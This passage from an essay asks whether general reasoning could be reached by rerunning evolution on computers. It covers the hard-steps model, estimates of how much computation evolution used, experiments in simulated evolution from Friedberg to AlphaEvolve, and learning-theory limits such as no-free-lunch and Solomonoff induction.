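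Carter compared the average time intelligence would take to evolve, if nothing cut the process short, with how long the Sun can support life. It would be an odd coincidence if the two were about equal. If the average were much shorter, people should have appeared early in the Sun's life, and they didn't. That leaves an average much longer than the Sun allows, in which case most stars would burn out before intelligence evolved on their planets. Where intelligence did evolve, it would usually do so late, because evolving early would take even more luck. Carter concluded that civilisations like ours are probably very rare.

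He pictured the process as a series of steps, some of them hard. A hard step is an evolutionary change that would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson developed this idea in the 1990s. In *The Great Filter* (1998), he argued that because the space near us looks dead, something must make it astronomically unlikely for any given piece of dead matter to give rise to life that spreads through space.

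Hanson illustrated hard steps with locks. Suppose you have one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and the average times they need are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You will almost always fail. *Great Filter*, a page on the website LessWrong, gives the average times in the rare runs that succeed:

| Lock | Average time with no deadline (hours) | Average time in successful runs (hours) |
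|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

In successful runs, the two easy locks take about their usual time. The hard ones all take about the same time, even though one is a hundred times as hard as another, and about that much time is left at the end. Even if the last lock needed a million years on average, its time in successful runs would hardly change. Someone who heard only about the successes could make a fair guess at how many hard locks there were, but not at how hard they were.

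Suppose a step has a small, constant chance λ₁ of happening per unit of time. The chance that it happens within time t is about λ₁t. Now suppose a second step, with chance λ₂ per unit of time, can't begin until the first is done. If the first happens at time s, the second has t − s left, and its chance is about λ₂(t − s). Adding up the chances of both steps happening, over every possible s, gives about λ₁λ₂t²/2. Each further step adds another factor of t, so the chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows as tⁿ, a result that Hanson also uses in *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*.

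The share of successful planets that finish by time t is the chance of finishing by t divided by the chance of finishing by T, when the planet becomes uninhabitable. The λs cancel, leaving (t/T)ⁿ, so the timing of the steps on these planets doesn't depend on their difficulty. On average, successful planets finish T/(n + 1) before they become uninhabitable.

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and has roughly 1.1 billion habitable years left, so about 0.8 of its habitable time has passed. If intelligence requires seven hard steps, about 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets that produce it would do so as early as Earth did. The same calculation works for other numbers of steps.

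| Hard steps | Successful planets at least as early as Earth | Average time left over (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 41% | 1.1 |
| 7 | 21% | 0.7 |
| 12 | 7% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.3 |

In 1983, Carter concluded that there could have been only one or two hard steps, because he thought Earth would stay habitable until the Sun left its stable phase. In later climate models, Earth becomes uninhabitable sooner, which raised estimates to about four to six steps, although a dozen is possible.

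The model implies that there can't have been very many hard steps, which helps the evolutionary argument. If there had been a hundred, only about one in five billion of the planets where intelligence evolved would have produced it as early as Earth did. So intelligence can't have depended on that kind of luck at every stage of its history. Hard steps should also be spread out, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one happened in the 6 million years since the human line split from the chimpanzee line. But even one might be enough to make human intelligence very lucky, because the model doesn't limit how hard any single step was.

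Carter's method also assumes that evolution keeps whatever it achieves. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extend it to include disasters that can undo a step. A long gap between steps gives disasters more time to undo earlier progress, so planets that complete all the steps will tend to have shorter gaps. Carter's method may therefore count too few hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom think the correction is small at plausible rates of catastrophe, because a longer period also gives more chances to complete each step.

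### Rare luck or slow oxygen?

Carter assumed the steps were difficult and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose up to four steps in advance (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) and asked what their dates imply about how long each one should take. They started with almost no opinion about these times, spreading their belief for each step evenly over every order of magnitude from roughly the time a bacterium needs to divide up to 10¹⁹ years, about two billion times as long as Earth stays habitable.

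The dates rule out very short expected waiting times but not very long ones. For a single step that occurs at rate λ, the likelihood that it occurs at time t, given that it occurs before the deadline T, is λe^(−λt)/(1 − e^(−λT)). As λ shrinks towards zero, this likelihood approaches 1/T, not zero. An expected wait of a trillion years therefore fits the record about as well as one of a trillion trillion years.

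In the three-step version (life, complex cells and intelligence), 27% of the initial probability was on rates that gave intelligence more than a 1% chance of appearing in time. Including the dates reduced that figure to about 0.2% and put about 94% of the probability on rates that gave intelligence less than one chance in a trillion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that intelligent life is exceptionally rare if it needs similar steps elsewhere.

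The fossils make fast steps unlikely, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between slow and astronomically slow depends entirely on the range of waiting times considered at the outset. The three-step model would have to exclude average waits above about 40 billion years to end up with even a 10% probability that the chance of intelligence is above 10%. They think such a limit is unreasonable given how little anyone knows about the steps, and that seems fair for the origin of life. It is less convincing for the growth of brains, because clever animals have evolved several times. The model counts intelligence as one step and uses none of that evidence.

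Mills and colleagues (*Science Advances*, February 2025) dispute an earlier part of the argument. Carter found it hard to think of anything that would have delayed the evolution of intelligence, so he dismissed the possibility that it is quick to evolve. People who study Earth's history can easily name one possible cause of delay, the lack of oxygen. The air contained almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need more than half of today's level. They could therefore have lived on Earth for only the last 9% or so of its history, and may have evolved fairly promptly once they could. Mills and colleagues propose that each of the other supposed hard steps also had to wait for suitable conditions.

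They also question the main sign of a hard step, that it happened only once. Other cases may be missing from the record. More than a billion years ago, the ancestor of plants and algae took in a bacterium that could photosynthesise, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If a group that small had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know about it. The first success may also prevent a second. For example, photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had first arisen.

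These are possibilities, and Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative requires that oxygen was likely to rise once photosynthesis existed. If the rise of oxygen was a fluke, human evolution still depended on luck, but in geology rather than biology.

In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson concedes that any one of the steps could have been delayed until conditions were right, but he finds it hard to believe that all of them were. The gaps between the major changes are roughly equal to each other and to the time Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts this, while on the other view it looks like a coincidence. On the list that Mills and colleagues use, the gaps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. This supports Hanson's view, but only modestly, because there are few gaps and people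 chose the steps already knowing the history. Hanson also asks why the sky looks empty if intelligence is easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues note that most people who search for alien signals aren't puzzled, because they have searched so little of the sky.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of the oxygen idea. They assumed that intelligence couldn't evolve until vertebrates lived on land, and that vertebrates couldn't live on land until oxygen was high enough. This made fast rates more probable, but over 60% of the probability was still on rates that gave intelligence less than one chance in a trillion. Even if low oxygen explains why intelligence didn't evolve sooner, it doesn't show that intelligence was likely once oxygen rose.

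However, a delay makes it less likely that hard steps came after it. Suppose the last stretch towards human intelligence couldn't start until about 400 million years ago. The window for it is then about 1.5 billion years long, and people appeared 27% of the way through. If that stretch included two hard steps, only about 7% of successful planets would finish it that early.

Observations of other planets may eventually settle the dispute. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. The hard-steps view can be tested on planets around red dwarfs, small stars that last about a trillion years. Life there would have 200 times as long to evolve, so even two hard steps would be 40,000 times as likely to happen in time. If those planets were as suitable for life as Earth, nearly all observers should live on them. Snyder-Beattie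 and colleagues therefore predict that something makes those planets much less habitable.

### Which luck matters to an engineer

The premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve is therefore uncertain when applied to whole planets. But intelligent life could be very rare for reasons that don't matter for AI. If the unlikely event was the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can ignore it, because they already have computers. They also don't have to wait for oxygen, so if Mills and colleagues are right, the problem needed much less searching than you would expect from the billions of years evolution took.

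Only luck in the design of brains would matter here, and the evidence about it is better. Convergent evolution is evidence against a nearly impossible step between the first nervous systems and the brains of crows, and the timing leaves room for at most one such step between apes and people. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that language could have been that step, if it required a rare combination of genetic changes that brought no benefit separately. Others think that language evolved gradually under natural selection, as eyes did.

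The other step that could have required great luck is the origin of the first nervous systems. Engineers who build networks of neuron-like units have copied at least part of that design, so they may not need the luck that produced it. But their systems would start with something evolution had already found. Repeating the search from the beginning might require simulating a vast number of planets to get one success.

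## The computing cost and the results of simulated evolution

If evolution did not need great luck to produce general reasoning, simulating one planet would be enough, and someone could in principle rerun evolution on a computer instead of engineering a reasoning machine. Whether that is practical depends on how much computation evolution involved and how much of it an engineer could avoid. People have run much smaller simulations of evolution since the 1950s, and their results give some idea of what a larger one would need.

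### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom counted only evolution since the first nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago. The world contains about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells, but much of their evolution may have gone into the chemistry that powers them, which engineers don't need to reproduce because they have electricity. Shulman and Bostrom also counted neurons instead of animals. The fitness function, which measures candidates to decide which survive, usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, and measuring how well a simulated brain performs requires running it.

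Most of the neurons belong to insects. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at a time. A honeybee has almost a million neurons, an ant 250,000, a fruit fly 100,000, and many smaller insects only a few thousand. If every insect had a fruit fly's brain, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. People barely affect the total, since before farming there were fewer than 10 million of them, with under 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

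The next step is the cost of simulating one neuron. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers, and FLOPS means FLOP per second. To replay a billion years in one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life did:

speed needed = 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × cost per neuron = 10³⁴ × cost per neuron

| Model of the neuron | Cost per neuron (FLOPS) | Speed needed (FLOPS) |
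|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as one unit | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The top agrees with the table, but the bottom is a thousand times too low. Their cheapest model costs about 1 FLOPS per neuron, so the range should start at 10³⁴. (Taking three orders of magnitude off 10³⁴, without first multiplying by the 1,000 FLOPS of the simple neuron, gives 10³¹. That may be how the slip happened.)

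The correction helps their argument that a century of steady progress in computing wouldn't be enough. The fastest supercomputer they had for comparison, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply speed by about 10¹⁵, which would just about reach 10³¹ FLOPS but fall well short of 10³⁴.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

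Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reached a similar total by a different method. TAI is transformative AI, software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra considered six biological estimates of how much computing it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. The largest, the evolution anchor, is all the computation that animal brains have done since the first neurons.

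Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOPS. With 10²¹ of them alive at any time, their combined rate is 10²⁵ FLOPS. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total computation since then is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra's figure is a total amount of computation, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's figures are speeds. A computer running at 10³⁴ FLOPS for a year does about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is close to Cotra's total. At 10⁴⁴ FLOPS, it does about 3 × 10⁵¹. The two estimates agree at the low end only if simulating each neuron takes about 1 FLOPS. If it takes 1,000, as in Shulman and Bostrom's very simple model, their low-end total is about 3,000 times Cotra's.

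Cotra treated the anchor mainly as an upper bound, and gave only about a 10% chance that training would take more computation than it implies. One reason was AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10²³ FLOP, less than the animals in the estimate perform in a second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first jellyfish-like creatures with neurons, and it is plainly more capable than that at StarCraft. But it plays only one game, and it learned partly from recordings of human players, so some of its efficiency came from knowledge those players already had.

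Cotra also said this anchor had received the least thought. The sum leaves out everything before true neurons evolved, and simulating the DNA of an animal with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating its nervous system.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects other people's objections to Cotra's estimate. The most common one is that Cotra counted the computation needed for the brains but not for the world they lived in, which a simulation would also have to compute, along with bodies that connect each brain to it. Nuño Sempere's estimates of the added computation range from 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to at least 4 × 10²⁹, which is negligible next to the 10⁴¹ for the brains. Another blogger, who wanted to simulate the whole Earth down to its molecules, arrived at 10⁶⁰. Nobody knows how much detail a world needs before intelligence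 can evolve in it, but simulating molecules seems excessive, since even a game as simple to simulate as chess rewards planning ahead.

Selection effects could also raise the total. If evolution was unusually lucky on Earth, producing intelligence would typically take more computation than it did here. Ege Erdil estimated that this correction could be as large as a factor of a million, which would raise the anchor to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

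Erdil also estimated an upper limit on the total by converting the energy that Earth received from the Sun into computation at the best efficiency that physics allows, and got 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Living things are far less efficient, so Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of a human brain instead and got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. With the efficiency of a whole human body, they got 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

These figures are meant as upper limits, yet they are lower than the number Cotra got by counting worms. They also depend on how much of the energy is counted. About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach Earth. At the efficiency of a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOPS on 20 watts, 10¹⁶ seconds of that sunlight would power nearly 10⁴⁷ FLOP. The lower figures make sense only if most of the sunlight is excluded, which requires deciding which part to count.

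### How far away that is

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run is that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Our World in Data puts it at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, about half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest, and the least certain estimates could be off by a factor of 31 either way. Neither problem matters much here, because Cotra's total is about 100 trillion times larger.

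Cotra also estimated that a human brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP between birth and the age of 32. GPT-6 Astra's training therefore used nearly a thousand times as much computation as a person needs to grow up and learn a profession, but still 14 orders of magnitude less than evolution.

Today's computers are just as far behind. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the Memphis data center of that name has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. *Largest AI Data Center* counts each H100 as 1,979 trillion low-precision operations per second, which gives a total of about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPS. At that rate, the data center would need around 1.4 trillion years to do 10⁴¹ FLOP, about a hundred times the age of the universe.

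Available computation is growing quickly. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and at that rate a training run would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in 22 years. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that rate a site would reach 10³⁴ FLOPS in about 25 years.

But the trends can't simply continue. Colossus 2 draws 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. At the same efficiency, a site with 10³⁴ FLOPS would need about 4 × 10²¹ watts, some 25,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Chips will get more efficient, but a plan to rerun evolution would still need some other way to greatly reduce its energy use.

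### What an engineer could skip

An engineer might reduce the computation needed in many ways. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, because it makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. In a very dangerous environment, animals die before extra learning ability can help them. An engineer could make the environment safer, set tests that get harder gradually, and notice when the population is stuck on a mediocre design. Testing a candidate might also take far less computation than running its brain for a natural lifetime. Cotra adds that ecology determined the size of animal populations, which were probably much larger than an efficient search would use, and that survival in the wild is a noisy measure of ability, since even a clever animal can be struck by lightning.

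Shulman and Bostrom say that the total savings in computation could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" for all anyone knows. To measure them, you would have to know how much computation an efficient search for intelligence takes, which is the question at issue. Nor can you estimate each saving separately and multiply them, because they overlap. For instance, if a large population was mainly a way to average out noise, a search that already uses clean tests gains less from a smaller one.

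The whole argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on this unknown number. Here is the speed needed to finish in one year, after each saving:

| Saving | From the low estimate (FLOPS) | From the high estimate (FLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁴ |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10²⁹ | 10³⁹ |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 10²⁴ | 10³⁴ |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 10⁹ | 10¹⁹ |

Colossus 2, at about 2 × 10²¹, could manage only the bottom row. At one corner of the table, an old laptop could evolve a human-level reasoner, while at the opposite corner no civilisation confined to one planet could. The estimates of evolution's computation don't show which corner is right, so it makes sense to look at the results of evolutionary searches that people have actually run.

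### One generation

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, often random ones. It scores each candidate with the fitness function and chooses parents, favoring those with better scores but not always picking them. It copies the parents with a few random changes (mutations) and often combines parts of two parents (crossover). The offspring become the next generation, and the program scores them and repeats the process.

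Whether simulated evolution works depends mostly on whether partial success earns a better score. Suppose a candidate is a string of 20 genes, each 0 or 1, and only one string is correct. If the score is the number of correct genes, a very simple program can find that string by repeatedly flipping one gene at random and keeping the change if the score goes up. Starting with 10 correct genes, it needs about 59 flips on average. If the score is instead 1 for the correct string and 0 for everything else, a candidate with 19 correct genes scores the same as one with none, so evolution amounts to guessing at random among 2²⁰ strings, or about a million.

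This is the difference between easy and hard evolution in miniature, and it is what the premise that intelligence was "non-hard" is about. (The computer scientist Leslie Valiant later developed a mathematical theory of which targets evolution can reach.)

### How learning can help

In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed that learning can make a hard evolutionary search easier. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, they simulated a population of 1,000 organisms, each with 20 genes for 20 possible connections in a small neural network. The network was useful only if all 20 connections were set correctly. Each gene fixed its connection as present, fixed it as absent, or left it open for the organism to set during its life. At the start, about half of the genes were open, a quarter were fixed correctly and a quarter wrongly.

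Each organism had 1,000 trials in its life. In each trial it set its open connections at random, and if it hit on the correct combination, it stopped. Its fitness was

1 + 19n/1000

where n is the number of trials it had left. An organism that never succeeded scored 1, and one that was born with everything right scored 20. One that succeeded after 400 trials had 600 left, so it scored 12.4 and was 12.4 times as likely to become a parent as one that failed. Children inherited their parents' genes, with crossover, but nothing that the parents had learned.

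A single wrongly fixed gene made success impossible. The chance of having none was 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so only about three organisms in the first generation could succeed. Most of those had 13 or so open genes, which made over 8,000 possible combinations, too many to try in 1,000 trials. On average, about one organism would succeed in every two randomly generated populations. But once one did, it had many children, and those who inherited more correct genes had fewer combinations to try and succeeded sooner. Learning thus gave an advantage to organisms with only some of the correct genes, whereas without it only a complete set would have helped. Within a few dozen generations, the wrong genes had almost vanished and the correct ones had spread.

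Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Learned behaviour gradually becomes innate without offspring inheriting what their parents learned.

Many genes stayed open, though. An organism with five open genes and the rest correct needs about 32 trials, which gives it a fitness of about 19.4 out of 20. Fixing one more gene raises that only to 19.7, so the selection pressure to fix it is weak. If real evolution works the same way, whatever an animal can learn quickly and reliably should remain learned rather than become innate.

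This saves many lives but no computation. A thousand organisms with a thousand trials each can use up to a million trials in one generation, which is about the number of possible strings, so trying every string would have been faster. An animal loses far less in a trial than in dying, so the savings in nature are large, but a computer has to run every trial. The simulation also assumes that an organism knows when it has the right answer, which is a strong assumption to make about reasoning.

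### Programs that evolve

The first serious attempt to evolve computer programs went badly. In 1958, Richard Friedberg of IBM described a simulated computer, nicknamed Herman, that ran programs of 64 instructions. A second program changed Herman's instructions at random. It recorded which instructions were in use when Herman gave the right answer and tended to replace those with poor records. The tasks were simple, such as copying one binary digit from one place to another.

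Herman did learn some of them. But Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, pointed out in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that it took about a thousand times as long as trying programs at random would have. Friedberg and two colleagues improved the method and gave the machine some useful instructions to start with, but it still did slightly worse than chance. Minsky blamed what he called the mesa phenomenon, in which most small changes to a program either do nothing or break it, so its score stays flat or changes abruptly.

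Minsky's criticism applies more to the method than to evolution, because nothing in biology guarantees that small changes have small effects in a programming language that people designed for other purposes. The criticism does show that random variation plus a score isn't enough, and that a badly designed search can be worse than no search.

In 2003, Richard Lenski and colleagues tested how a better fitness landscape would affect evolution. They used Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. The ancestral program could only copy itself. The most complex task in the experiment was EQU, which compares two numbers digit by digit and reports where they match. The programs' language had only one built-in logical operation, NAND, and performing EQU requires at least five NANDs.

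In the main experiment, programs also earned extra processor time for eight simpler logical functions. The bonus doubled with each level of difficulty, from twice the speed for the easiest functions to 32 times for EQU. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of another 50 in which Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU.

That result is strong evidence that intermediate rewards matter. No particular simpler function was essential, and some of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful when they first appeared, so the experimenters didn't have to know the exact route in advance. But they did have to know what a simpler version of the goal looked like, which is easy with logic functions. For general reasoning, it is much less clear what would correspond to the eight easier tasks, or even whether a sequence of tasks leads there.

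The ancestral program in Avida could already copy itself. In 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether that ability can arise by chance. They filled a simulation with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and they came from a minimal programming language in which programs can rewrite themselves and their neighbours. In each round, the computer joined strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program, and separated them again. There was no fitness function. Almost nothing happened for a long time, but in about 40% of runs, a string that copied itself appeared within 16,000 rounds and took over the population.

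So selection can start in some settings without a designer to define success, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no replicators arise by chance in SUBLEQ, another very simple language. The replicators that did arise were good at little besides copying themselves. Leaving out a fitness function keeps people from building their own goal into the system, but then nothing particularly favors the development of reasoning.

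### Searching for a way to learn

A search can also aim for a method of learning instead of a finished ability, so that nobody has to design the learning rule.

AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google described in 2020, evolved complete learning algorithms from empty programs. Each program had one part that set up its memory, one that made predictions, and one that could change the memory after receiving the correct answer. Mutations inserted, removed or altered instructions, which were drawn from a list of 65 mathematical operations. At each step, the system picked a few programs at random, copied the best of them with a mutation, and discarded the oldest program in the population. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of small picture, such as cars and birds.

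Acceptable algorithms were as rare as one program in 10¹² even for a trivial task, so random search was unlikely to find one. Evolution did better, producing linear models and then small neural networks that learned by gradient descent, the standard way of training networks. It later produced refinements that researchers had also invented, such as averaging the weights over time. The best evolved algorithm classified 84.1% of the test pictures correctly, against 82.2% for a simple, human-designed two-layer network.

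This answers Minsky's objection, at least on a small scale, because evolution greatly outperformed chance. It also shows that a search can find the basic idea behind modern machine learning without anyone putting it in. But people had supplied much else, including matrix multiplication in the list of operations, a division into three parts that treated learning and predicting as separate jobs, and labelled examples for every task. The search also rediscovered methods that were already decades old.

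Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further by searching for a reinforcement learning rule, in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025. The rule was a neural network that took in an agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and determined how the agent should change its predictions and behaviour. Many agents, each starting from random weights, learned to play Atari games under the current version of the rule, and the system then adjusted the rule to increase their rewards. The resulting rule beat every existing one on the Atari games, and a version developed in a wider range of environments did well on games not used in the search.

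Byrnes could no longer say that people have invented every well-known learning rule. Oh and colleagues calculated which small change to the rule would have improved the agents' results, and made it. They didn't have to test rules one at a time, so Byrnes's point about expense also looks weaker.

That makes the search far more efficient than natural selection, but also less like it. People invented the outer method, a form of gradient descent, and chose the games and the scores. The experiment shows that one designed rule can find a better one. It doesn't show whether a process with no designed rule at any level could do the same, and a rule that does well on Atari games still falls short of general reasoning.

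### When a language model makes the mutations

The most productive evolutionary systems now don't mutate at random. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, the candidates are computer programs and a language model proposes the changes. The system gives the model a promising program from its archive, along with other good attempts and their scores. The model suggests an edit, an automatic checker runs and scores the new program, and the system keeps the good ones in its archive. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. It also found improvements to Google's data centers and chips.

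AlphaEvolve is evolution in the sense that it copies, varies and selects, but it does not start from scratch, because a language model proposes the variations. A string of 64 bytes has 16,320 possible one-byte changes, and as Minsky saw, nearly all of them are useless or fatal. The language model skips most of these because it was trained on an enormous amount of human-written code and mathematics. AlphaEvolve thus automates the experimenter's role in Turing's plan for a child machine.

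DeepMind's tests support this reading. AlphaEvolve did worse when the researchers turned off the evolutionary loop, so the search contributes to the results. It also did worse with only a smaller language model, so the model's knowledge matters too.

AlphaEvolve's successors in 2026 also start from language models trained on human text. *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, which Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in January 2026, goes further than AlphaEvolve by continuing to train the model while it works on a single problem. The model learns from its own attempts, so it can develop methods that nobody taught it, but it already knows how to program when it starts. Such systems are good evidence that machines can make discoveries, but they provide very little evidence about whether a machine could reach that point without human text.

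### What hasn't evolved yet

No simulated evolution that started without human examples has produced a general reasoner, or anything close to one. The evolved programs can compare numbers, copy themselves, sort small pictures or learn to play video games. None can make a workable plan for a kind of problem that its designers never thought of. No one has built a simulation that keeps producing more capable creatures for as long as it runs, as life on Earth seems to have done. Most stop producing anything interesting once they have exhausted the rewards that their designers put in.

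This should not count much against the full-scale version of the evolutionary argument. The search by Oh and colleagues was large, running about a thousand chip cores for 64 hours, but it used at most about 10²² FLOP. Cotra's total for evolution is 10¹⁹ times that. A search using so little of that computation could fail to produce general reasoning even if a full-scale search would succeed.

The failure so far to evolve general reasoning should count more heavily against the hope that the savings are enormous. If the computation needed were 25 orders of magnitude below the low estimate, a year on a machine with 10⁹ FLOPS would be enough, and researchers have had faster desktop machines for decades. They may not have found the right tests or the right kind of program to evolve. In that case, finding them is the hard part, and it is being done by people who already know how to reason.

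## Mathematical limits on learning without assumptions

Evolutionary searches so far have been too small to show whether general reasoning can develop from scratch. Theorems about learning hold regardless of how much computing power is available. Some limit what any learner can do, and others show how little a learner needs to assume.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996, David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that, averaged over every possible problem, no learning method beats any other on examples it hasn't seen. A small case of the theorem is easy to prove.

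Suppose a box has three switches and a light, and each of the eight possible switch settings leaves the light either on or off. A learner has seen six of the settings, all except the two in which the first and second switches are both up. In those six, the light was on exactly when the first switch was up. Four rules fit everything the learner has seen, because the light could be on or off in each of the two unseen settings. A learner that continues the pattern predicts "on" for both, while a contrary learner predicts "off" for both.

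| True answers for the unseen settings | Accuracy of "on, on" | Accuracy of "off, off" |
|---|---|---|
| on, on | 100% | 0% |
| on, off | 50% | 50% |
| off, on | 50% | 50% |
| off, off | 0% | 100% |
| **Average** | **50%** | **50%** |

Any other pair of predictions also averages 50%. The same is true of larger problems. For any unseen case, half of the rules that fit the data give "on" and half give "off", so either prediction is right under half of them.

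The theorem counts all 256 possible rules for the box as equally likely, so it gives no reason to bet on the learner that continues the pattern, although most people still would. This is the same as assuming that someone wired the box by tossing a coin for each setting, in which case the six known results would be no guide to the other two. Nearly all possible rules lack a pattern. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and fewer than one rule in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten binary digits shorter than the full list of answers. A learner can succeed only if some rules are more likely than others in the world and the learner favours roughly the same ones.

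Learning therefore requires some inductive bias, and so does evolution. In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for search. An evolutionary algorithm does no better than trying candidates at random when its performance is averaged over every possible fitness function. Natural selection worked because, in the real world, similar organisms tend to survive about equally well. Evolution therefore isn't an example of learning without assumptions, although its assumptions came from physics and chemistry rather than a programmer.

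*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as general as a person's. It defines AGI relative to a range of tasks, a way of scoring them and a budget of resources, and argues that strong claims about AGI are undefined without these. It also proves that no program can correctly decide, for every system, whether that system qualifies. This limits testing but doesn't prevent anyone from building such a system, just as people routinely write programs that stop even though no general method can tell whether any given program will.

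### How weak can the assumptions be?

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that assumes only that some computer program generates the data. It uses every program whose output begins with the data so far, and weights each program's prediction by 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in binary digits. This weight is the chance that L coin tosses would spell out the program. If only two programs fit, one 10 digits long that predicts a 1 and one 13 digits long that predicts a 0, their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the predictor gives the 1 a probability of 8/9.

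Solomonoff's predictor makes a limited number of mistakes. To prove this for a world without chance, suppose a program of 1,000 binary digits prints an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. The total weight of all the programs that fit the data is never more than 1, and it never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, because the true program has that weight and always fits. Each time the predictor gives the correct next digit a probability of one half or less, the total falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 1,000 times.

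A similar bound holds when the world involves chance. The squared difference between the predictor's probability and the true one, summed over infinitely many steps, has an expected total of at most about 0.35 times the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities.

This is the strongest mathematical result in favour of learning from scratch. The predictor starts with no knowledge of objects, space, numbers or language, but learns to predict any world that a program can generate. In Marcus's terms, k is zero and r is just a programming language.

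The choice of language still matters. Switching languages lengthens every program by at most the length of a translator between the two, so it can't ruin the predictor in the long run, but it can add many early mistakes. The problem is worse when the learner has to act. Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor to an agent called AIXI, which chooses actions to maximise reward. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen language can make AIXI expect disaster from every course of action but one. AIXI then never tries the others, so it never gets evidence that its expectation was wrong.

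The predictor is also impossible to run. To work out the votes, you have to know which programs will eventually print the data, but some programs compute forever without printing another digit, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them. If you keep running more programs for longer, your estimate will approach the right answer, but you can't tell how close you are. Even with a time limit on each program, there are far too many to run. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 binary digits, while Cotra's estimate for all of evolution was 10⁴¹ operations. Very weak assumptions are enough for a learner with unlimited computation, but a real learner needs either stronger assumptions or a way to use the weak ones with much less computation.

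### Do ordinary networks prefer simplicity?

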